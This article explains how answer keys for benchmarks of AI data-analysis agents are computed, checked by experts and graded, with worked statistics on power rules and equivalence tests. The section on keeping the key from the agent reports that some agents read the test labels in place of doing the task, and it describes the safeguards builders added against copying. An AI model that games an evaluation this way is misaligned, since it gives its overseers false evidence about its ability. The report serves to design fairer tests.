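# Ground truth for evaluating AI scientific agents: reference computations on a dataset and truth about the population

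## What counts as the right answer when an AI agent analyses data?

An AI scientific agent is a system that uses a language model to plan an analysis, run code on data and report a conclusion. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, require decision autonomy, meaning that the system rather than a person picks the next step. Researchers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks have an answer key, which holds a stored answer to each task. The agent never sees the key, and a program or a person compares the agent's report with the stored answer.

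One such task is the hypothesis "DCM patients show significantly lower LVEF than normal controls." Dilated cardiomyopathy (DCM) is a disease in which the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, stretches and weakens. Left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) is the percentage of its blood that this chamber pumps out with each beat. Normal controls are people without heart disease. In *VERITAS*, Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026) gave a team of agents this hypothesis and heart scans of 30 DCM patients and 30 controls. The agents measured the left ventricle in each scan, compared the two groups and answered yes. This counted as correct because the answer key labels the hypothesis "supported".

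"Correct" could mean here that a sound analysis of those 60 scans gives this result, or that the answer matches the conclusion of a published study. It could also mean that people with DCM in general, very few of whom were scanned for this project, have a lower LVEF than people without it. All three agree for this hypothesis, as expected, because doctors diagnose DCM partly by a low LVEF.

In another case from the same benchmark, the reference computation disagrees with what researchers believe about the population. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) thickens the heart muscle, and one hypothesis is that the left ventricle, when full, holds less blood in HCM patients than in controls. Stoffl and colleagues included it as a positive control, meaning a hypothesis that researchers already believe and that a sound analysis should support. Their calculation on 30 patients and 30 controls did not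 support it, so the answer key lists it as "refuted" and an agent that gives the textbook answer is marked wrong.

### The statistics behind a verdict

The 60 people measured in the DCM comparison are the sample. The population is the wider group that the hypothesis is about, which here is everyone with DCM and everyone with a healthy heart.

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, including the population it refers to. One candidate here is the difference in average LVEF between all adults with DCM and all adults without heart disease. The hypothesis is not specific enough to identify that or any other estimand. "DCM patients" might mean people at diagnosis or people after years of treatment, whose hearts may have partly recovered, and "lower" might refer to averages or to ranks. The agents in VERITAS compared averages and the calculation behind the answer key compared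 ranks, but the gap in LVEF was so wide that this choice did not affect the label.

Effect size is how large a difference or relation is. In the agents' run, the DCM group averaged 18.6% and the controls 61.2%, a difference of 42.6 percentage points. Analysts often divide such a difference by the typical spread within the groups, which is about 6.9 points here. The result, called Cohen's d, lets them compare effects across different measurements. Here d is about 6.2, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large.

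The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this big in a sample if the population had no difference. For the DCM comparison it is 7.33 × 10⁻²⁹. Analysts call a result significant when its p-value is below a chosen significance threshold. Stoffl and colleagues use the customary 0.05, so a p-value of 0.04 would also have counted as significant. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the population value in 95 of every 100 repeated samples, and here it runs from 39.1 to 46.1 points. Both the p-value and the interval are calculated as if the 60 people were drawn at random from the population, so they account only for chance variation between samples. If a hospital scanned mostly severe cases, the interval would be centred on the wrong value for the population.

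Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. With 30 people in each group, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations would reach significance 48% of the time, and a difference of 0.8 standard deviations 86% of the time. The smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) is the smallest effect the analyst would count as meaningful. For this hypothesis, Stoffl and colleagues set it at 0.8 standard deviations, or about 5.5 points of LVEF given the spread in these groups.

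The choice of smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) affects how a non-significant result is interpreted. Stoffl and colleagues treat such a result as a refutation if the test had at least 80% power to detect an effect the size of the SESOI, and otherwise as "underpowered", meaning there is too little data to tell. The same non-significant result from the same 60 scans would therefore count as "refuted" under a SESOI of 0.8 and as "underpowered" under one of 0.5.

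The word "significantly" in the hypothesis adds another complication. Statistical significance is a property of a test on a sample, not of a population. Because the hypothesis describes a population but uses a term that applies only to a sample, readers can easily mistake a result about 60 scans for a conclusion about the disease.

### Dataset, paper, population

A dataset-level answer is the result of a stated analysis on the data supplied. The analysis has to be stated because different analyses of the same data can give different answers. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) describe a cancer dataset with a few extreme points, where a straight-line fit finds a highly significant link between a tumour's mutation burden and its purity, but a rank-based test finds none. The analysis that a benchmark's builders choose and run to produce the answer key is the reference computation.

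Some questions are only about the dataset. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) presents an agent that answers questions about a person's own readings from a continuous glucose monitor. If the wearer asks for last week's average, the question doesn't concern any wider population, so applying the right function to the readings gives the true answer, apart from sensor error. An answer key computed this way becomes a problem when evaluators use it to grade a claim about patients in general.

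Another kind of answer key is the published conclusion. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the raw data from 20 biology studies, with instructions on method, and a program compares the agents' output tables with those of the original papers. The best of 13 models, GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, which is roughly the share of its outputs that matched closely enough to keep their biological meaning. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of key includes any errors in the original papers. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that an agent that spots a paper's error and produces the right number is therefore marked wrong.

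Some benchmark builders keep both the paper's number and the number computed from the data. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark on earth-system data, has "document truth", the figure in the source document, and "execution truth", the figure its builders reconstruct with public tools. Miao and colleagues nearly merge the two. For P-Bench, their set of 425 hypothesis tests on real data, they reran the source analyses, dropped those they could not reproduce, and took the answer key from the rerun after checking it against the published claim. Paper and data therefore agree on the remaining tasks because of how the tasks were selected. This agreement is good evidence against typing errors and lost code, but it cannot show whether the original sample resembled the population, because the rerun uses the same sample.

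The population-level truth, the value or relation that holds in the wider group, is in none of these files.

### Why builders want a key that a program can check

One reason to grade by code is the number of runs. Stoffl and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of 64 hypotheses, for 640 runs per method and more than 7,000 across a dozen combinations of method and model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* rates human graders as the gold standard for quality but slow and expensive. It describes grading by code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes a form the programmer did not foresee. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, adds that a program gives the same score every time and that flattery cannot change it.

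Flattery is a concern because the usual cheap alternative to checking answers with a program is to use another language model. *VeriGraph* (2026), for example, has a model judge whether answers to data-analysis questions are right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists the known weaknesses of such judges: the order of the candidates can affect their judgments, they tend to prefer their own writing, and their agreement with people varies with the task. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts comparing literature reviews ranked the human drafts first, but the model judge rated humans at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2,490 for overall usefulness on the Elo scale used in chess.

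That judge, however, was uncalibrated and was grading long prose. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five domain experts relabel samples of its judges' decisions without seeing the judges' labels. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. A model judge can therefore be good enough, but its users have to check it against human labels for the kind of decision it will make. A fixed rule that compares two labels does not need this check.

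The other reason to use computed answers is training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks each attempt against a known answer, and the training procedure makes successful behaviour more likely. This requires many known answers. Miao and colleagues note that real ones are scarce because papers report selected results and public datasets need cleaning, so they generated 8,642 synthetic tasks and computed the answers with a program. Nine tenths of the reward depended on how close the agent's p-value was to the computed one, and one tenth on the decision whether to reject the null hypothesis. The resulting model, Fisher-R1-14B, outperformed GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on P-Bench. Training against computed answers can evidently teach an agent to choose better statistical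 tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that an answer can still pass the check without being correct.

All of this pushes builders towards questions that can be answered from the supplied data alone. *AutoSciBench* (2026), a system that generates benchmarks automatically, counts a question as verifiable only if it has one unique answer that a program can grade by exact match, judging from the question and the data that the agent receives. "Does this analysis of these 60 scans give p < 0.05, with DCM lower?" easily meets that test, but "Do people with DCM have a lower LVEF?" meets it only if everyone tacitly reads it as the question about the scans.

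### Software has tests

Grading by program is natural in software, where Anthropic sums up the question as whether the code runs and the tests pass. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, works this way. The tests define what the program must do, so a program that passes them has, to a first approximation, succeeded.

Passing automated tests shows only approximately that a code change is right. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects in that benchmark review 296 AI-written code changes. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project, according to The Decoder. The maintainers were not perfectly consistent, though, as they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. OpenAI reports that some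 tests are also too strict and can reject valid solutions, because they were written to check one particular change.

So software can also pass a check without being right, but people can find out by running the program on new inputs or asking the maintainer what is wrong with it. Checking is easier still in mathematics, where a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. Nobody can directly inspect the average LVEF of everyone with DCM. A grader who doubts the answer key can scan another 60 patients, which takes months and a good deal of money, but the result is still only a larger sample.

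*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) bases its argument on this difference. Each failed test narrows the range of candidate programs for a coding agent, whereas a data-analysis agent that tries another model or set of exclusions on the same data mostly produces more plausible explanations. The paper argues that only new experiments, controls and replications rule explanations out, and that a significant result on a single dataset does not verify a scientific claim. It objects to publishing such results as findings. A benchmark builder can accept this argument and still use a dataset-level answer key to measure whether an agent picks the right test and runs it properly.

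### The limitation that the VERITAS authors state

Stoffl and colleagues list as a limitation that their verdicts come from reference computations on the given datasets, which an expert validated. They call this "strictly necessary" for mechanical verification, meaning grading by a fixed rule without human or model judgement, and add that the verdicts "may reflect dataset-specific rather than population-level effects".

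"Strictly necessary" is slightly too strong, because a program can compare an agent's verdict with any stored label, including one from a large trial or a clinical guideline. But such a label would be unfair to the agent, which sees only the patients in the dataset, and a faultless analysis of 60 people will sometimes contradict the guideline. For the HCM hypothesis, if the builders had stored the accepted clinical view, an agent that analysed the scans as they did would have been marked wrong. The accepted view may be right and these 30 patients unusual, or the measurement may differ from the one clinicians have in mind, but the answer key can't show which explanation is correct. A competent agent can at least match a key computed from the data it was given.

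The drawback is that the hypotheses are still worded as statements about patients. The best VERITAS configuration reached 81.4% verdict accuracy on the hypotheses that its data could test, taking the majority answer over repeated runs. That figure measures how often its verdicts agreed with calculations on two public collections of scans, one of 150 people's hearts and one of 501 people's brains.

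## How is an answer key computed, checked by experts and graded by machine?

Miao and colleagues built P-Bench's 425 tasks and their answer keys from other researchers' results in economics papers with public data, cancer papers with data on the cBioPortal website, and biostatistics teaching material at Vanderbilt University. One task uses a randomised trial among older people living alone in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The agent receives the trial's data table, a description of the columns, and the question of whether phone therapy reduces depression three weeks later. The hidden key gives an effect of −0.0873 points on a depression scale from 0 to 15, a p-value of 0.876, and the decision not to reject the null hypothesis of no effect.

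To produce such a key, builders choose a study, obtain its data, run or rewrite its analysis and record the output. Specialists then review the task. The builders also decide how close an answer must be to the key to count as correct, and where to keep the key so that the agent cannot reach it. Each step reveals different mistakes, but some mistakes go undetected at every step.

### Choosing a study and getting its data

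A study is usable only if other people can work with its files. For BixBench3, Koch and colleagues accepted a paper only if its raw data were public, it came with at least four result files to grade against, and the analysis looked likely to finish within 24 hours on a 32-processor machine. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 110 tasks from published code for *ScienceAgentBench*, an early benchmark of this type, and immediately dropped four whose programs ran too long or were too hard to install. This screening excludes studies with missing data or unusable code, but the keys then come mostly from researchers who share their files, so the tasks are not a random sample of science.

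A model may have read a paper during training, so *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) used only studies first published between July and September 2026, after the latest training cutoff reported by the developers of the eight models it evaluates. It narrowed 404,019 records in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to 25 tasks, giving low priority to findings that the model GPT-6 Sol could guess from the question alone. In each task, the agent has to find and download the right public files and select the right people before it can calculate anything.

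### Running the analysis again

Miao and colleagues built an AI pipeline on Anthropic's Claude Code to extract statistical claims from the sources and match each one to its data and code. The pipeline ran each analysis on a clean machine, one with none of the original authors' files or settings, so that missing files and manual steps would show up. It took the p-value and the decision from the log of that run, which avoids the typing errors of printed papers. The pipeline kept a claim only if the run led to the same decision as the published result. This check also catches claims paired with the wrong code.

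For economics, the builders ran the script the authors had deposited. For biology, they ran a new program written from the paper's methods section, and for the teaching material, the published course analysis. A deposited script contains every decision the authors made, including those they forgot to mention, but rerunning it on any machine reproduces its mistakes. Rewriting the analysis might expose such mistakes, but it requires guessing at whatever the methods section leaves out.

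Some of these decisions change which people the answer key describes. One P-Bench task is to determine whether patients in a coma die in hospital at a different rate from a comparison group, using data from SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospitalized adults. The study has 9,105 observations, but the reference analysis uses only 5,732 of them (63%) after filtering and handling missing data. If staff recorded more measurements for the sickest patients, the patients included in the analysis may differ from those left out.

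Another problem is that many analyses use random numbers, so the same program can give different results. Chen and colleagues had nine graduate students rerun programs they had not prepared themselves. The students refined 29 tasks and dropped one because randomness made its result hard to reproduce.

### Data that the builders altered

Miao and colleagues also deliberately damaged some of P-Bench's datasets to imitate messy real data. A sound analysis of an altered file may no longer give the original study's number. For the synthetic tasks used in training, they therefore ran the standard method on the altered data, with a standard repair such as deleting rows with missing values, and stored the result as the answer key. This key describes the altered file, which is one step further than the original data from any real group of patients.

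The P-Bench paper describes how the team altered the data but does not say whether they recalculated the answer keys afterwards. If they did not, an agent has to repair the data well enough to get close to the original number. Either way, an agent can miss the key by choosing a different but reasonable repair. The 7-billion-parameter version of Fisher-R1, the team's own agent, met the strict pass rule on 57.2% of the clean tasks and 23.1% of the altered ones. Poor handling of bad data probably explains much of that gap, but some of it may come from reasonable repairs that differ from the builders', and these two figures cannot separate the two causes.

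### Keys taken from papers, shared code or one scientist

Koch and colleagues grade an agent's output against the papers' own files. This works only if the agent uses the same method as the paper, because a valid alternative can produce numbers in a different format or on a different scale. The instructions therefore specify the tools, settings and filters, so a good score shows that an agent can carry out a given plan.

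*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) takes its answer keys from code that intensive-care researchers already share. Its 28 tasks involve standard quantities calculated from hospital records, such as the SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. The team calls the shared code widely adopted but "not clinically validated gold standards", and publishes a list of its known flaws. For example, the code gives an organ a score of zero, meaning normal function, when its measurements are missing. Its conversion table for drugs that raise blood pressure omits angiotensin II, so an agent that correctly counts this drug will not match the key for patients who received it. The team kept these flaws because correcting them would have changed the target answers and required new runs.

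In one of their comparisons, covering ten tasks, some agents received written guidance that clinicians had reviewed, and others received the text of the shared reference code. Both groups matched about 83% of the values on average, but only 7 of 100 runs with the guidance passed every strict check, compared with 49 of 100 with the code. Whether a whole table agrees seems to depend on small conventions in the code that the guidance does not convey.

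*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a scientist's own solution as the reference. Its seven tasks follow an experiment in which researchers use light to switch on nerve cells in fruit flies and film how the flies walk. For some tasks, people had labelled the right answers by hand, so the team scored both the agent and the scientist's program against the labels and required the agent's score to come close to the scientist's. For tasks without labels, such as calculating a fly's speed and turning from its track, the agent had to reproduce the scientist's output within a set margin, so an agent that does better than the scientist is marked as deviating.

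### What the experts check

P-Bench's reviewers, who have training in statistics and biostatistics, compared each finished task with its source. They checked that the question, data and answer key agreed, and repaired or removed tasks with mismatches. For ScienceAgentBench, nine specialists, from senior doctoral students to professors, filled in a questionnaire on each task. They judged whether the task was realistic work in their field and whether the instruction described the program accurately and in the field's terminology. They also supplied background knowledge and corrected the marking scheme. As a result, the team revised 41 instructions and removed three unrepresentative tasks. The final benchmark has 102 tasks.

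M4Bench assigned two clinicians to each task from a group of four. All four are co-authors, and M4Bench states that this is not external validation. For TerraBench, trained reviewers accepted 50.9% of the proposed tasks. Their agreement beyond chance, measured on a sample, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

Reviews like these are good at finding vague questions and code that does not fit the question. Horstmann and colleagues first asked agents to compare strains of flies without saying what counts as one sample. Agents pooled the data in different ways, some of them valid, and got different p-values, so the team rewrote the instruction.

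None of the reviews involves new data. Another P-Bench task is to determine whether mutations in the gene PTEN are associated with metastatic disease (cancer that has spread) in people with colorectal cancer. In the reference analysis of 2,396 tumour samples, the odds of metastatic disease are about 40% lower in patients with a PTEN mutation (odds ratio 0.603, p = 0.0146). A reviewer can confirm that the statistical model suits a yes-or-no outcome and adjusts for age and sex, and that the odds ratio matches the log. To learn whether the association holds for patients elsewhere, somebody would have to fit the same model to records from other hospitals, which expert review of a benchmark does not normally include.

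The wording of this task makes the gap easy to miss, because the research question is about patients "in this tumor sequencing cohort" but the hypothesis below it mentions only "colorectal cancer patients". A specialist might notice an answer key that contradicts what the field believes, as with the heart-volume hypothesis in VERITAS, but would see no reason to object to a plausible association, even if it held only at one hospital.

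### How close is close enough?

Builders must give the grading program a rule for when two answers count as the same. Exact match requires the answer to be identical to the stored one, which suits labels such as "reject". Calculated numbers rarely agree to the last digit, partly because statistics packages have different default settings, so most builders allow a margin of error, called the tolerance. For lists, they use set match, which compares the lists' members.

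A set match can be strict or lenient. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the agent looks for existing drugs that might work against COVID, and its top five must match the stored top five, so an agent that finds only four of them fails. BixBench3 grades lists of genes by the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the two lists. Two lists of five that share four items score 8/10, or 0.80, which is exactly the pass mark.

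| Builders | Stored answer | When an answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues (P-Bench, strict rule) | p-value and decision | same decision, and p-values less than 0.5 apart after conversion to z-scores |
| Horstmann and colleagues (significance tests) | p-values for each fly strain | same side of the thresholds 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, or p-value within 10% |
| Koch and colleagues (BixBench3) | published data file | agreement scores for rows, columns and values multiply to at least 0.80 |
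| Ill and colleagues (M4Bench, strict rule) | table of values | required rows present, and 85% to 100% of the values correct in every graded column |
| Li and colleagues (BioStudyBench) | estimate with confidence interval | estimate inside the paper's 95% interval |

Suppose a reference computation gives p = 0.048 and an agent gets 0.052 because of a small difference in software. The two results provide practically the same evidence. Under the P-Bench rule the agent fails, because one value is below the threshold of 0.05 and the other is above it. Horstmann and colleagues would pass it, since the values are within 10% of each other. They added this margin so that trivial numerical differences would not determine a grade.

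P-Bench also allows a tolerance, but only if the answer's decision matches the key's. Miao and colleagues convert each p-value to a z-score, which is roughly how many standard errors an estimate lies from zero. The formula is z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96 and one of 0.01 becomes 2.58. An answer passes the strict rule if its z-score differs from the key's by less than 0.5.

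In the Indian trial, this tolerance can decide the grade. The alternative hypothesis in the task is that therapy reduces depression, so an agent might reasonably run a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in that direction. The key's p-value of 0.876 must be two-sided, because the estimated effect is a slight reduction and a one-sided test would give a value below 0.5. The agent's p-value would be half the key's, or 0.438. The z-scores are 0.16 for the key and 0.78 for the agent, a difference of 0.62, so the agent would fail despite using the same model, finding the same effect and drawing the same conclusion. It would pass with a tolerance of 1.0, which Miao and colleagues also tried.

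The choice of rule affects scores across the whole benchmark. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right decision in 58.3% of its attempts. When the p-value also had to be close, its score fell to 38.4% at a tolerance of 1.0 and 30.5% at 0.5. The rule can also change the order of models. Qwen-3-Coder-30B was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on decisions alone, with 59.8%, but slightly behind under the strict rule, with 27.8%.

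Benchmark builders can give partial credit so that an answer just outside the margin of error doesn't score zero. In TerraBench, the margin is the largest of a fixed error, a percentage of the true value and a minimum set for that type of quantity. An answer inside the margin scores 1, and the score then halves with each further margin of error. If the true value is 200 and the margin is 10, an answer of 208 scores 1 and an answer of 220 scores 0.5. However, partial credit can hide how few runs are entirely correct. In M4Bench, agents with guidance matched 84% of the values on average, but only 25 of their 280 runs passed every strict check.

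### Where the tolerance comes from

Horstmann and colleagues set their tolerances with scientists, based on how much valid solutions differ and how much error later stages of the analysis can absorb. They then tested other tolerances. They describe their results as robust to reasonable variation, which is fair for most tasks but not for two. In the task of calculating features of the flies' movement, ten of twelve attempts passed under the chosen tolerance and none did when they halved it. In the task of splitting each leg's motion into steps, doubling the tolerance turned three failures by OpenAI's Codex agent into passes. Whether an attempt is marked "passed" or "failed" on these two tasks therefore reflects the choice of tolerance as much as the agent's performance.

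Koch and colleagues derived their pass mark from expert ratings. Specialists rated 25 files made by one model on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant that any differences from the published file left its main interpretation intact. The files rated 4 or more had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark. This is better than picking a round number, but some files that experts considered good enough fail because they scored below that average, unless they all scored exactly the same.

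BioStudyBench takes its tolerance from the source paper's confidence interval, so nobody has to choose a number. But the interval allows for chance differences between samples, and an agent that downloads the survey used in the paper is analyzing the same sample. Any difference between the two estimates then comes from choices in the analysis. The interval is also widest for small studies, so the least precise findings are the easiest to match. In one study of magnesium and depression, it runs from an odds ratio of 0.83 to 1.03, which covers both a 17% reduction in the odds and a slight increase. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong analysis can fall inside the interval and a defensible one outside it.

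Horstmann and colleagues mention an alternative they did not use, which is to have two scientists solve the same task independently and measure how far apart their answers are. The grader could then accept an agent's answer if it differs from the reference by no more than a second expert's would. The obvious obstacle is time, since some stages of their pipeline take a specialist days to months to build.

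### Keeping the key from the agent

An agent with access to a computer may look up the answer instead of working it out. In early trials of ScienceAgentBench, some agents that were supposed to train a prediction model opened the test file and reported the true labels. Chen and colleagues replaced those labels with dummy values such as −1 and kept the real ones for grading. They also removed five data points at random from most test sets. A program recited from memory would load the original public dataset and so produce output of the wrong length.

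Later benchmarks need more safeguards because their agents can use the internet. In BixBench3, an agent must request access to websites outside an approved list, and a language model refuses requests that could lead to the original paper or its processed data. Ill and colleagues run agents in isolated containers and then search the run records for signs of copying, including output files byte-for-byte identical to the answer key. In BioStudyBench, the search tools return only material dated before the agent's cutoff, and none of the 8,071 records they returned had a later date. These measures address copying, but they cannot rule out that an agent guessed the answer or already knew it.

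### Errors in the key

Some mistakes in an answer key are found only when agents fail. Horstmann and colleagues noticed that agents kept failing one task, which puts the flies' tracks into a common coordinate system, on the same few recordings. They looked at the images and found that the reference coordinates were flipped. In the movement-features task, they found a bug in the reference code's angle calculation and errors in the scientist's definitions that had survived several rounds of peer review. Two other features had correct references but margins so tight that sound answers failed. In the statistical task, the scientist's code silently left out some of the flies' steps, and agents that had no way of knowing this got different results.

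The team corrected all of this while it was still designing the tasks. That probably made the benchmark fairer, but looking for repeated failures mainly finds keys that reject good answers. It misses keys that accept bad answers or contain a mistake the agents also make, because these cause no failures. Horstmann and colleagues found a likely example in ScienceAgentBench, where a program for counting cells could be off by 30 cells on average and still pass. Some images contain as few as nine cells, so a program that found none in such an image would be well within the limit.

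Strict grading can also change a published ranking even when the answer key's values are correct. In BixBench3, Claude Opus 5 came seventh of 13 models with a score of 0.41. On three tasks it formatted some files incorrectly, for example by labelling a column "Col-0" where the instructions required "col0_tpm", and the grading program treated the column as missing. When Koch and colleagues left those three tasks out for every model, Opus 5 came second with 0.455, behind GPT 5.6 Sol with 0.458. They count these errors as failures to follow instructions, which is reasonable because most other models got the names right. But they present the score as the share of files that keep their biological meaning, even though renaming a column does not change what its numbers mean.

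## What does a dataset-derived key look like in full?

VERITAS is a good example for tracing an answer key from scans to labels, because Stoffl and colleagues list every hypothesis with its label and, for most, the test and its statistical power. Half of the 64 hypotheses are about the heart and half about brain tumours.

The heart scans come from ACDC, an MRI collection with five groups of 30 people: those with DCM, HCM, a previous heart attack, or an abnormal right ventricle, and normal controls. Each scan shows the heart at its fullest and at its emptiest, and experts have outlined both ventricles and the heart muscle. The brain scans come from UCSF-PDGM, a University of California, San Francisco collection of 501 people with diffuse glioma, a brain tumour that spreads into the surrounding tissue. The tumour was grade IV, the most aggressive grade, in 396 of them and grade II in only 56.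 The records also give age, sex, genetic markers, how much of the tumour the surgeons removed, and survival.

Stoffl and colleagues wrote each hypothesis with an expected answer in mind. They based the 37 positive controls on well-established clinical findings. Another 12 are negative controls, which should fail, such as the claim that DCM patients have a higher LVEF than normal controls. Four have no biological basis, such as a link between the number of frames in a heart scan and the patient's weight. Six are about groups that are probably too small to give an answer, and five need data that the collections lack, such as blood pressure.

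By a count of the list, 10 of the 12 negative controls reverse a positive control. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that answers yes to everything. But one comparison then determines two labels, so if the scanned patients were unusual, both labels would be wrong about the population.

### From scans to labels

The builders' pipeline has six steps:

1. Load the expert outlines of the heart or the tumour.
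2. Calculate the measurement that the hypothesis mentions, using the same software functions that the agents can use. For the claim that the left ventricle holds less blood in HCM, this is its volume when full, in 30 patients and 30 controls.
3. Run the standard test for that type of question. Differences between two groups get a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares ranks, and correlations get Spearman's method, which also uses ranks. Survival questions get a log-rank test or a Cox model, and questions about a measurement that need adjustment for other variables get a linear regression.
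4. Record the group sizes, the group averages or medians, the effect size with its 95% confidence interval, and the p-value.
5. Look up the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) stored with the hypothesis, and calculate the power of the test to detect an effect of that size.
6. Assign a label by a fixed rule.

A domain expert validated the results. The agents go through similar steps, but they start from outlines drawn by an AI model called SAT instead of the expert outlines, and they choose their own statistical test.

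These differences can change a label. One hypothesis is that the left ventricle holds less blood after it contracts in HCM patients than in controls, and the key labels it "supported". Stoffl and colleagues ran VERITAS with two teams of models, one of frontier models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini) and one of smaller models on local computers. When they applied the labelling rule to each team's statistics, the most common label over ten runs was "supported" for the local team and "refuted" for the frontier team. All of these labels came from data on the same 60 people.

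The rule itself is short:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p below 0.05, and the effect is in the direction that the hypothesis claims |
| Refuted | p below 0.05 with the effect in the opposite direction, or p of 0.05 or more with at least 80% power at the SESOI |
| Underpowered | p of 0.05 or more with less than 80% power at the SESOI |
| Invalid | the data cannot test the hypothesis, or the agent's run failed |

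"Refuted" therefore covers two different findings. DCM patients clearly don't have a higher LVEF than controls, because the scans show that theirs is far lower. For the claim about HCM and the full ventricle, "refuted" seems to mean only that the test found no significant difference, so the label depends on the power calculation.

### How the power calculation works

Power depends on the number of patients and on the SESOI. It does not depend on the result. Some analysts calculate power from the effect they have just observed, but that figure only restates the p-value, and Stoffl and colleagues deliberately avoid it. For a comparison of two groups, their formula is:

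power = P(|T| > t*), where T has noncentrality λ = d₀ × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

Here d₀ is the SESOI in standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. T is the test statistic, and t* is the value it must exceed for the result to be significant. If the true effect were exactly d₀, T would follow a noncentral t-distribution, so its values would scatter roughly around λ from sample to sample, with a spread of about 1.

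With 30 patients in each group, the square root is √15, or 3.87, and t* is 2.00. A SESOI of 0.8 gives λ = 3.10. Most samples would then produce a T above 2.00, so the power is 0.86. A SESOI of 0.5 gives λ = 1.94, which is just below the threshold, so the power is only 0.48. A SESOI of 0.2 gives a power of about 0.12.

This formula is for a t-test, but the key uses the Mann-Whitney test. The two tests have nearly the same power when the measurements follow a bell curve, so the mismatch matters little for most of the heart hypotheses.

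### A non-significant result can still favour the hypothesis

Suppose 30 patients differ from 30 controls by 0.5 standard deviations in the hypothesized direction. The test statistic is 0.5 × 3.87 = 1.94, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below 0 to just above 1.0. The power to detect the SESOI of 0.8 is 0.86, so the rule gives "refuted".

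That is the wrong conclusion to draw from such data. The interval includes 0.8, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as the SESOI. The observed difference is closer to 0.8 than to 0, and a result like this is about three times as likely if the true difference is 0.8 as if it is 0. The evidence therefore weakly favours the hypothesis.

The rule fails here because power describes results over many samples, while the confidence interval describes the analyst's own sample. Even over many samples, a true effect exactly as large as the SESOI would give a non-significant result, and so a refutation, one time in five at 80% power, the minimum that the rule accepts.

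Decades ago, drug researchers used a similar rule to show that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. They usually tested for a difference at the 0.05 level and required an estimated power of 0.80. *A comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) compares this practice with two one-sided tests (TOST), which have since become the field's generally accepted method.

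TOST is an equivalence test, meaning a test for the absence of any effect large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains it for psychologists, who often take a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one journal, and almost all of them based the conclusion on non-significance alone. The analyst sets a lower and an upper bound, such as −0.8 and 0.8 standard deviations, then runs one test of whether the effect is significantly above the lower bound and another of whether it is significantly below the upper bound. If both succeed, the analyst can reject effects at least as large as the bounds. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

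One of Lakens's examples is a replication of a finding that exposure to organic food makes people's moral judgements harsher. The groups had 95 and 89 people, and their averages differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The bounds were 0.384 points in either direction. Both tests were significant, so the researchers could reject any effect larger than that, which is a much stronger conclusion than "p was above 0.05".

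For the invented comparison above, the test against the upper bound gives (0.5 − 0.8) × 3.87 = −1.16. The result would have to be below −1.67 to succeed, so TOST does not show equivalence. The effect is also not significantly different from zero, and Lakens calls this combination "undetermined". With 30 patients in each group and bounds of 0.8, TOST shows equivalence only if the observed difference is below about 0.37 standard deviations. The VERITAS rule gives "refuted" for any non-significant difference, which here means up to about 0.52 standard deviations.

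Switching to TOST with bounds of 0.8 would not require many more patients. According to Lakens, 28 people per group are enough for 80% power if the true effect is zero. Bounds of 0.5 would need 70 per group, more than twice as many as ACDC has.

Another remedy is to keep the VERITAS rule but raise its power requirement from 80% to 95%. At 95% power, the confidence interval is so narrow that practically every non-significant result also passes the equivalence test. Many of the brain tumour hypotheses already have a stated power above 0.95, so the fault in the rule affects only a minority of labels. The label for the HCM hypothesis, which has a power of 0.86, is one of those affected.

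The condition for "supported" has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the SESOI. With 396 patients in one group and 56 in the other, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations is enough to be significant. The SESOI for several comparisons of these two groups is 0.8, so an effect about a third of the size that counts as meaningful would still be labeled "supported". In Lakens's scheme, such a result can be both significantly different from zero and equivalent to no meaningful effect, but VERITAS has no label for this combination.

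### Why have an "underpowered" label at all?

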